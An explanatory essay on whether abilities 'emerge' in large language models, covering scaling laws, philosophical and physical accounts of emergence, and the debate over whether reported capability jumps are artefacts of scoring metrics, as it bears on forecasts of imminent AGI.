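# Emergence in Large AI Systems and the Testability of Forecasts of Imminent AGI

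## Language models, scaling and the argument in dispute

In AI research, emergence usually means that large neural networks have abilities that smaller networks of the same kind lack. The word has older senses in philosophy and physics. During the 2020s, people also began using the idea to argue that if new abilities keep appearing as systems grow, general intelligence may be one of them, perhaps soon. Critics reply that nobody can test a forecast based on surprises. The dispute depends on how developers build language models and how much they can predict about a larger one.

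### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text. Software called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are usually whole words if the words are common and fragments if they are rare. In an example from the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the tokenizer keeps "beautiful" whole but splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den".

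The network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which there are millions in small models and more than a trillion in the largest. The parameters start out random. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the actual token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

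This loop lowers the loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Researchers average it over many tokens, and they usually measure it on text held back from training so that a model cannot score well by memorising.

Pre-training runs the loop over a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. The compute required, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Facts and skills are not written into the network by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a piece on emergence that people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm, and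 that what a finished model can do is "discovered, not designed".

A freshly pre-trained model continues texts rather than answering questions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of instructions with good responses. They also collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, train a second model to imitate those judgements, and use its scores as a reward. For mathematics and programming, the reward can instead come from a program that checks whether the proof or code works. Van Duijn and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in reasoning to models trained along these lines. A checkable reward does not require a human text to imitate, which matters for the argument below.

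The trained model still only turns text into text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary computer code called a harness. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The model writes a command to run the tests, and the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the job is finished or abandoned. The harness also provides memory by storing notes and adding them to the text when they are relevant. An agent can therefore gain an ability because its developers enlarged the model, changed the rewards or just rewrote the harness. Changing the prompt can also be enough. CSET cites the discovery that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at mathematical tasks without further training.

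### Scaling laws

The regularity behind most talk of growth is a relation between loss and compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers (the network design behind today's language models) with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. As long as neither model size nor data held the other back, the loss fell along a power law:

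$$L = a \cdot C^{-k}$$

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and k are constants that the researchers fit to their measurements. For compute used as efficiently as possible, they found that k is about 0.050 and, with C in petaflop-days, a is about 2.66. One petaflop-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

At one petaflop-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11 percent. The first such increase brings the loss to 2.37 and raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token from about 7 percent to a little over 9 percent. The second brings the loss to 2.11. Halving the loss from any starting point takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

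No one derived this law from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend must level off, because language contains unpredictability that no model can remove. They also found that two of their fitted curves contradict each other when extended to around a trillion parameters, an estimate that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

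Kaplan's group had advised spending most new compute on bigger models. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. The first large correction came in 2022, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced much of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one fixed schedule for the size of the parameter updates, which understated how well short training runs could perform. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but with over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

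Hoffmann's group also wrote the floor into the formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, fitted at about 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The other two terms are the loss added by using a finite model and finite data. Loss therefore still declines smoothly after the correction, but the practical recipe drawn from that decline no longer holds.

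### Loss is not ability

Chinchilla and Gopher also show that such a formula does not predict how well a model performs particular tasks. With the fitted constants, it gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, a difference of under 3 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across many school and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula cannot predict that gap because it has no term for performance on examinations, arithmetic or any other task.

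Kaplan and colleagues recognized from the start that smooth gains in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to steady economic growth, which doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. Later measurements support them to a fair degree. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on how task performance follows from pre-training loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the experimental setting could alter the trend completely. On a few tasks, bigger models have done worse. Van Duijn and colleagues describe one in which models judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, after seeing examples in which the good bets had all happened to win.

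Loss is still informative about ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even when their architectures differ, provided they were trained on the same mix of data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which task accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions. A forecast of ability therefore depends on two relationships, one between compute and loss and the other between loss and performance on the task in question. Researchers have measured the first over many orders of magnitude, but they have to establish the second separately for each task, and for some tasks they have not managed it.

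### Where the strongest models stand

As of late 2026, the strongest models work as agents on long technical tasks and have settled some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Anthropic presents *Claude Fable 5.2* as its most capable model for technical work, with strengths in coding, finance and the sciences. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hundreds of other long-standing problems had already been solved with AI since September, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The models' performance on everyday work is more uneven. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from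 inside OpenAI and Google show models completing far shorter tasks there than benchmark trends imply.

### From emergence to imminent AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at or above human level on most cognitive tasks. Exact definitions differ, so a forecast can come true under one and fail under another. The argument that emergence could soon bring about AGI has the following steps.

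1. Large learned systems gain new features as they grow.
2. These features could include general intelligence, or reflective agency, the capacity to assess one's own beliefs, desires and intentions, to endorse or reject them, and to act on the result.
3. Growth continues.
4. So AGI may arrive soon.

Scaling laws do not establish premise 1. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims that are often both called the scaling hypothesis. The weak hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law of compute. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unpredictably as loss falls. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's curves are evidence for the weak hypothesis, but the argument depends on a claim much closer to the strong one.

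The best-known support for premise 2 comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin reconstruct his reasoning as follows. A model that predicts text it has never seen cannot be relying on memory alone, so it must have compressed the regularities of its training data into something shorter. People wrote that text about a world, and for reasons, so a good enough compression would have to contain a working model of the world and of the people in it. If this is right, there is no obvious limit to the abilities that better prediction might produce. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis and regard it as only partly tested. It also doesn't show that a system would have reflective agency, since the system might model people who examine their own aims without examining any aims of its own.

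"Growth" in premise 3 can mean several things, and one kind of growth can occur without another. If it means more human text, limits are in sight. Van Duijn and colleagues note that developers have already used almost the entire internet for pre-training, though they also describe ways around this, including agents that produce new training data by acting. If it means faster progress by any route, the recent evidence supports the premise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports on a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. This kind of progress is not the quantity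 on the horizontal axis of a scaling law, so evidence that it is speeding up is not necessarily evidence that the quantity is growing.

The "could" in premise 2 supports only a "may" in the conclusion, and nothing in the premises supports the word "soon". Predicting a date would also require premises about how fast systems are growing and how much growth is enough. People who accept the same facts disagree sharply on this point. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, suggests that the Riemann proof may be a sign that superintelligence is close, or may instead show a kind of intelligence that does not reach far beyond mathematics and coding.

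Another objection to the argument as a whole is that abilities that appear unpredictably cannot be forecast in a testable way. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin grant that the weak hypothesis can be refuted, since the loss could stop falling. The strong hypothesis, however, does not specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. If a model lacks an ability, a defender can always say that the next one will have it, so no observation counts against the claim. The same difficulty faces anyone who infers from what today's models lack that larger ones will lack it too, because if abilities appear without warning, their absence now is poor evidence that they will be absent later.

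The strength of the objection depends on whether the abilities are inherently unpredictable or researchers just can't predict them yet. CSET mentions forecasting contests in which researchers in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would perform on certain tasks a year later. Their predictions for 2023 were much better, but two rounds are too few to settle the question.

The premises raise some conceptual questions: what makes a feature new, and what a system would have to do to count as reflecting on its own aims. Other questions call for experiments on whether abilities really arrive suddenly, whether training builds new structure inside a network or only refines what it has copied, and whether models can do things nobody trained them to do. A forecast that gives a date also raises the question of which observation, by which day, would show it to be wrong.

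## What emergence means

George Henry Lewes brought the term "emergence" into philosophy in 1875 to describe wholes whose behavior is not just the sum of what their parts do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, accounts of emergence try to combine dependence with autonomy. A tornado depends on the air, water and dust in it, but a meteorologist can understand tornadoes without knowing particle physics. The accounts differ on what this autonomy consists of.

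The least demanding definition of emergence is novelty, meaning that the whole has a property none of its parts has. Wetness is an example, because a single water molecule is not wet. The physicist McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines emergence by novelty. He adds that nobody has established whether the other features people associate with emergence, such as unpredictability and sudden change, are necessary or sufficient for it. Novelty is a broad criterion. It includes the roundness of a circle, since no point on the circle is round, and the many properties of a filing cabinet that its drawers lack. Most people who argue about emergence in AI mean something narrower.

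### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a narrower notion, meant to match how complex-systems researchers use the word. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a large-scale property of a system as weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rule governing the parts and the conditions acting on them, but only by simulation. Simulation means applying the rule to all the parts, then to the result, and so on.

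Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. If the grid starts with an R pentomino, a cluster of five live cells shaped roughly like the letter R, the cluster spreads and throws off debris in no apparent order. The only known way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run the game. Bedau reports in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that the growth stops after 1,103 steps.

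Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even a being that could calculate at unlimited speed would have to go through the 1,103 steps. The strict definition is hard to apply because someone may yet discover a shortcut, which would show that the property was never weakly emergent. However, Bedau allows for degrees. A looser version covers properties that people can in practice find only by observing or simulating the whole system. This version is more useful for AI because no one can prove that a large network has no shortcut.

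Strong emergence is a much bigger claim than weak emergence. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the level below. He kept almost the same definition in his 2006 chapter *Strong and weak emergence*. Chalmers thinks a being that knew every physical fact about the world could deduce the chemistry, the biology and even the economics, but not the facts about consciousness, which he considers the one clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain could not deduce what it is like to see red. If so, physics needs extra fundamental laws that connect brain states to experiences.

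Bedau finds irreducible powers of this kind "uncomfortably like magic". He also points out that their defenders keep citing the same few decades-old papers, a bad sign for a supposedly scientific idea. His objection counts against strong emergence as a research programme but does not refute the argument about the colour-blind scientist.

Chalmers also uses the term "weak emergence", but he defines it as a phenomenon being unexpected given the rules for the parts. Unlike Bedau's definition, this one depends on what the observer expects.

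### Coarse-graining

Physicists usually mean something else by emergence, and their main reference is Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Physicists knew all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they explained it.

Anderson used three molecules to show how a difference in size can become a difference in kind. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so it has no lasting orientation. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, turns inside out at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. The laws of physics are the same for the left-handed and right-handed forms in all three cases, but the sugar stays in one of them. Anderson called this broken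 symmetry, and he thought it explained much of what is new about large pieces of matter.

Later writers put the point in terms of description. For Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, emergence is present when researchers can replace many small-scale variables with a few large-scale ones and still predict what the system will do. This replacement is coarse-graining. Temperature is the standard example, because it replaces the speeds of all the particles in a gas with one number:

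$$T \approx \frac{m}{3N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^2, \qquad \frac{\Delta T}{T} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here N is the number of particles, m is the mass of each, v_i is the speed of particle i, and the units are chosen so that Boltzmann's constant equals one. ΔT is the typical size of the random fluctuations, so the second formula gives them as a share of the temperature. With 100 particles, the fluctuations are 10 percent of the temperature, so temperature is a poor guide. With 10^22 particles, roughly the number of air molecules in an empty drinks can, they are one part in 100 billion. Temperature is therefore a good variable only for large systems, but it becomes one gradually as N grows, since neither formula contains a jump.

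A system can be emergent in both this sense and Bedau's, even though he requires that there be no shortcut and the physicists' sense requires a description that works as one. The outline of the system's behaviour can be predictable even when the details are not. In a variant of the Game of Life that Bedau calls 3-3 Life, a cell needs exactly three live neighbours to be born or to survive. Every starting pattern he describes soon shrinks to a few small figures that stay still or blink. Anyone who has watched enough runs can predict that much about the next one, but has to run it to find out exactly which figures will remain, and where.

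### Ice, a glider and a calculator

Freezing water is a clear case of emergence in the physicists' sense. Liquid water is, on average, the same in every direction, whereas an ice crystal has rows and planes, so it has less symmetry than the laws its molecules obey. Ice is also rigid, so pushing one end of an ice cube moves the whole cube. A few variables, mainly temperature and pressure, largely determine when water freezes, whatever the individual molecules are doing. Whether freezing is weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense is unknown, because nobody has found a short derivation of the freezing point from the forces between water molecules or shown that there can't be one. Freezing is not strongly emergent, because the positions of all the molecules determine whether they form a crystal.

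A glider in the Game of Life is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Chalmers counts gliders as weakly but not strongly emergent, because nobody would expect them from the rule but they still follow from it. By Bedau's definition, the motion of a lone glider is not even weakly emergent, because anyone who has watched four steps can work out, without simulating the rest, that a million steps will carry it 250,000 cells. Finding out whether a given jumble of cells will ever produce a glider usually does require simulation. The glider also allows a modest coarse-graining, since its position, heading and phase are enough to predict its future until it hits something.

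The pocket calculator is hard to classify. It can multiply, though none of its transistors can. Its multiplication is not weakly emergent, since anyone with pencil and paper can work out what the display will show without tracing currents through the circuit, and nobody would call it strongly emergent. Yet the calculator has good coarse-grained variables, because the digits in its memory predict what it will do next and the exact voltage at each transistor hardly ever matters. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, written largely from the perspective of complexity science at the Santa Fe Institute, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) accept that all engineered systems screen off small-scale detail in this way. They explain that people rarely call such systems emergent because someone designed them to behave as they do. Chalmers had a similar reaction to programs in COBOL, an old business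 programming language, which seemed to him less emergent than neural networks because the programmer had already put the complexity in.

So ordinary usage includes a condition about origins, that the result should be "something for nothing", as Chalmers puts it. A language model fits this condition badly because, although nobody wrote its parameters by hand, developers adjusted all of them towards a target using an enormous amount of human text.

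### Three uses in machine learning

Krakauer and colleagues find three kinds of claim about emergence in language models. The first is that an ability improves sharply as the model or its training data grows. The second is that a model has an ability that nobody specifically trained it to have. The third is that a model has formed an internal model of the world, or part of it, by predicting tokens.

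A system can have any one of these without the others. Suppose developers train ever larger networks to recite one long poem and give credit only for a perfect recitation. The score could stay at zero until a network is big enough to store the whole poem, then leap to 100 percent. The ability would jump with scale, but the developers trained for it, and storing a poem requires no internal model. A language model might instead get slightly better at translating Danish with each increase in size by matching phrases from bilingual web pages. Nobody set out to train it to translate, but its ability doesn't jump, and matching phrases doesn't require an internal model either. The best-known candidate for a system with only an internal model is Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues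 note that scaling played no part in this, and that the network does what its makers trained it to do, which is predict legal moves.

Evidence for emergence in one of these senses is therefore not evidence for the others. This matters because the argument that emergence could soon bring about AGI uses all three. A jump on a benchmark seems to support the premise that new features appear as systems grow. The premise that these features could include general intelligence relies on abilities nobody trained for, and the reasoning about compression that Ilya Sutskever made well known relies on internal models. Calling all three "emergence" does not justify moving from one to another without further evidence.

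### What would count in a trained network

Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a new ability comes with a new organisation inside the network. At a minimum, researchers would have to identify coarse-grained variables that explain or predict the behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations. (Weights are most of a network's parameters, and activations are the numbers it computes as it runs.) Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that at least some of them typically hold where the term applies.

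1. Scaling: adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation, which allows a new and simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly as some control variable, such as temperature, passes a threshold, and the new organisation again allows a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms compressed representations and uses them to do its task more accurately or more cheaply.
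4. Novel bases: the system acquires a small internal "alphabet" whose elements it combines to encode many different things, much as a screen mixes every colour from red, green and blue.
5. Generalization: abilities that arose from one task also serve for different ones.

For the scaling condition, Krakauer and colleagues look for a break in a scaling law, meaning a size above which the curve needs a different exponent. They treat the unbroken law as a baseline. A loss that follows one power law over many orders of magnitude is, if anything, a sign that nothing has reorganised.

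Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which complex behaviour can arise. In what they call knowledge-out systems, complexity comes from interactions among simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, although no one selected or trained its atoms to do that. In knowledge-in systems, such as organisms, brains, economies and language models, complexity comes from a rich environment, and adaptation has adjusted each part individually. These systems can still show emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds, in which each bird stays close to its neighbours, matches their direction and avoids hitting them, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles.

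This difference is why they say that outward behaviour can't establish emergence in a trained system. When water freezes, nobody has tuned the molecules one by one to produce ice, so the change itself is good evidence that they have reorganised. When a language model starts to pass a test, there are more ordinary explanations. A large enough network can approximate practically any function, and training may have fitted it piece by piece to the one the test requires. The test questions may also resemble examples in the training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. An abrupt improvement proves little by itself, because an ordinary program missing its last control loop also goes from useless to working once a programmer adds the loop. The comparison with melting and freezing is also weak because temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model refers to billions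 of interdependent parameters, a vast body of text, or both.

As some networks grow, their loss on new data falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Some researchers had proposed it as a case of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues do not accept the pattern alone as evidence, because ordinary linear regression can produce it too. But they accept unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a type of image-processing network, because the peak of the loss coincided with a change inside the network, in the statistical structure of its weights.

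Their argument against relying on behaviour seems right to me as a point about evidence, and it does not depend on how anyone defines "emergence".

They write that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. It is less clear that a system's history of training should count against calling its properties emergent, since natural selection also tuned the birds in the flock.

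Even when a network has an emergent capability, Krakauer and colleagues do not regard it as emergent intelligence. A calculator is highly capable but not intelligent, because it cannot connect one of its procedures to another or adapt them to a new purpose. To them, intelligence means solving a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas, often by analogy. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists apply by analogy to gravity, static electricity, sound and electromagnetism. They summarize this as "less is more" and think language models show at best the opposite, a growing stock of separate skills that takes great resources to acquire.

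They wrote this in September 2025, and AI has since settled some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Their comparison with calculators now seems weaker, since nobody had a procedure that would produce the proofs. They could still doubt that these systems are intelligent, because they define intelligence by the economy of the process, and a correct proof is little evidence of how economically it was found. But under that definition, a system could match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and so count as AGI, without being intelligent, so their doubts about emergent intelligence are not a forecast that AGI is far off.

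### Facts and words

Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a neural network is a nonlinear dynamical system whose abilities are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology. The network is nonlinear because its units do more than add up their weighted inputs. If they only did that, any number of layers would be equivalent to one, and the network could not learn complicated patterns. The ability to recognise a cat, for example, is spread across weights throughout the network, and Havlík sees no way to work it out from what each neuron does. He adapts Bedau's idea that emergent properties can be derived only by simulation, arguing that the only way to learn what a network will be able to do is to train it.

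Part of his evidence is that training is extremely sensitive to the initial weights. He cites an experiment in which changing one of them by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as choosing them all again at random. This shows that nobody can predict the final weights by inspection, but it leaves open whether anyone can predict the network's abilities. Kaplan's group could fit smooth curves to the loss, which would hardly be possible if networks with different random starting weights ended up with very different losses. A system's details can be chaotic while its overall behavior is regular, as in a gas or in 3-3 Life.

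Although their conclusions differ, Havlík and Krakauer's group both reject a jump on a graph as the definition of emergence and want a definition that refers to what happens inside the network. Havlík argues that if developers had only ever built large models, nobody would have seen that small ones lacked certain abilities, yet those abilities would have had the same causes.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "emergence". Havlík concludes that a network's abilities must be emergent because its neurons produce them together and no single neuron has them. Bedau calls this nominal emergence, and Krakauer's group could accept all of it and still not call the abilities emergent. No experiment would decide between these uses of the word. Havlík's reasoning also applies to a calculator, because its transistors are simple nonlinear components that do together what none can do alone.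 He could answer that engineers can trace a calculator's steps but not a network's, but then emergence would depend on what people are able to follow.

Havlík and Krakauer's group differ on the factual question of whether a network's behaviour can be explained in terms of its internal parts. Havlík holds that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to use a detailed account of a network's neurons to deduce how it generalises. Krakauer and colleagues leave the question open and ask researchers to look. Suppose researchers found a small set of internal variables that predicted a model's answers, and that changing those variables changed the answers as expected. Krakauer's group would count this as evidence of emergence. It would undercut one of Havlík's main reasons for claiming emergence, though he could still use the word. If researchers found only a huge collection of unconnected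 rules of thumb, Havlík would still say that something had emerged, but Krakauer's group would disagree.

They also differ in emphasis on how much of an ability was already present in the training data. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more information about the world language contains, the weaker the case for emergence. Havlík stresses that nobody can predict a model's abilities from its training data. Both could be true, and researchers can study the question by controlling what goes into the data.

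Havlík treats jumps, untrained abilities and the rest as signs of one underlying process. But they can easily occur separately, which is a reason to doubt this. If a network can show any one of them alone, none reliably indicates the others or a common cause.

### Whether the AI debate needs strong emergence

The argument about AGI does not require strong emergence. A language model's output can be calculated from its weights, its input and the random numbers that the software uses to choose among likely tokens, and anyone with enough time could repeat the arithmetic. Small rounding differences between chips don't change this, because they are physical facts that the calculation could include. Havlík accepts that a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, which leaves its behaviour deducible, although his phrase "in principle" can sound like a claim of strong emergence.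 A strongly emergent ability would require the chips in a large data centre to do something that the physics of chips does not account for, and nobody in this debate claims that they do.

Consciousness is the possible exception. If Chalmers is right, nobody could deduce whether a network has experiences, even from complete information about its computations. But he distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour, and a system could have emergent qualities that don't affect what it does. AGI is a matter of performance, and so is reflective agency, which consists in assessing one's own beliefs and aims and acting on the result. Reflective agency would involve strong emergence only if the assessing also had to feel like something.

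Weak emergence is enough to make forecasting difficult, but how difficult depends on the system. In 3-3 Life, a forecaster who has seen a few dozen runs can predict how the next will end, though not in detail. In Conway's original game, changing a single cell can alter the whole outcome, and past runs are little help. Measurements are needed to determine where growing language models fall between these two.

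## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

The claim that language models gain abilities in surprising leaps has two parts. An ability appears suddenly if a modest increase in scale takes models from failure to success. It appears unpredictably if nobody could have foreseen it by studying smaller models. Either can be true without the other. For example, a total solar eclipse darkens the sky within minutes, yet astronomers can predict it centuries ahead. Share prices mostly move in small steps, but few people can predict where they will be in a month. Unpredictability is what makes forecasting hard, but most of the early evidence was about suddenness.

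### The jumps reported in 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave "emergent ability" its usual meaning in machine learning, an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The paper concluded that such abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. This is true of accuracy, because if the smaller models all score zero, extrapolation gives zero for larger ones too. But a different measurement of the same small models might still have made the ability predictable.

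The evidence for sudden jumps came from graphs that plot each model's accuracy on a task against the compute used to train it, with compute on a logarithmic scale. On many tasks, accuracy stayed near the level of guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose well above it. In most of the tests, the prompt gave the model a few worked examples before a new question, so a jump may partly reflect better use of examples.

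Three-digit addition is the standard example. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, in several sizes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 percent. Wei and colleagues date the ability to the 13-billion-parameter version, although it got most of the sums wrong.

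Those two models were the largest in the series described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). By Wei's figures, the larger one took about 13 times as much compute to train. The series had no model in between, so the graph cannot show whether accuracy jumped at some point in that range or rose steadily through it.

Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, provides better evidence of unpredictability. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size. Brown's group suspected that the network's design or training objective was to blame, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google then scaled up PaLM, a model of the same general design as GPT-3, and at 540 billion parameters it beat chance without the change these experts had suggested.

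Some techniques also helped only models above a certain size. Asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers to mathematical word problems only once it had around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, although another team soon used it to improve smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues therefore warned that no ability has a fixed size threshold, because better data or training methods can lower it.

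They also anticipated the main objection to their work. On six of the tasks where accuracy had jumped, they measured the loss on the correct answer as well as accuracy. The loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was flat, so those models were making progress that accuracy didn't show. But they said this did not explain why accuracy jumped or let anyone predict where it would.

### How a score can produce a jump

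Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a mathematical model. They assume that the loss per token on a task falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting one token right then rises smoothly too:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p = e^{-L(N)}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Suppose that a correct answer is n tokens long and that a model scores a point only if it gets every token right. If its errors are independent of one another, then

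$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{\,n}, \qquad \text{average number of wrong tokens} \approx n(1-p)$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability of getting each token right | Share of answers fully right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A model that gets half its tokens right would get only one answer in a thousand completely right, so on a graph it would look no better than a model that knows nothing. The formula also implies that halving the loss replaces the accuracy with its square root. If the loss halved repeatedly, accuracy would rise from 0.01 percent to 1, 10, 32 and then 56 percent. On a test with 100 questions, an accuracy of 0.01 percent would almost certainly show up as zero. A short test and a strict score therefore make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

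Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. A model gets full credit for a question if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other, and no credit otherwise, so a small change in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that their assumption of independent errors is false. For example, a model that loses track of a carry may get several digits wrong at once. They use the formula only to show that smooth progress can produce curves shaped like the published ones. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) points out that their version does not cover models that always choose the most probable token, because whether those models are correct depends on the right token's rank rather than its exact probability. It replaces p with the chance that the right token ranks among the top k. This chance is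 still raised to the power n, so longer answers still give a sharper bend.

GPT-3's results on sums show roughly how much the formula can explain. If we assume, as a simplification, that every answer has three digits and that the model produces them one at a time, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to getting 22, 43 and 93 percent of digits right. That is still a large improvement, but even the lowest figure is above the 10 percent expected from random guessing.

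### Scoring the same answers differently

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the publicly available GPT-3 models, which came in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted only perfect answers, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. But performance improved gradually with model size when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer.

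They also generated more test questions, which showed that even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^n predicts. This result is more convincing because it shows some ability in the smallest models even under the strict score. However, four model sizes are too few to rule out a jump between two of them.

They next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers had contributed for testing language models. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics ever showed signs of a jump. In a list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 percent involved one of two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only for choosing the right option. A metric used on most tasks would appear in most of the jumps anyway, so the percentage alone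 proves little. But BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and a jump on one metric generally did not appear on the others.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the jumps depended on the metric, using Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. It rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped, using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is one for the right option and zero for the others. The jumps disappeared. The paper also cautions that BIG-Bench offers tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family, so a few would probably show jumps by chance.

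Finally, they deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They produced similar jumps with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

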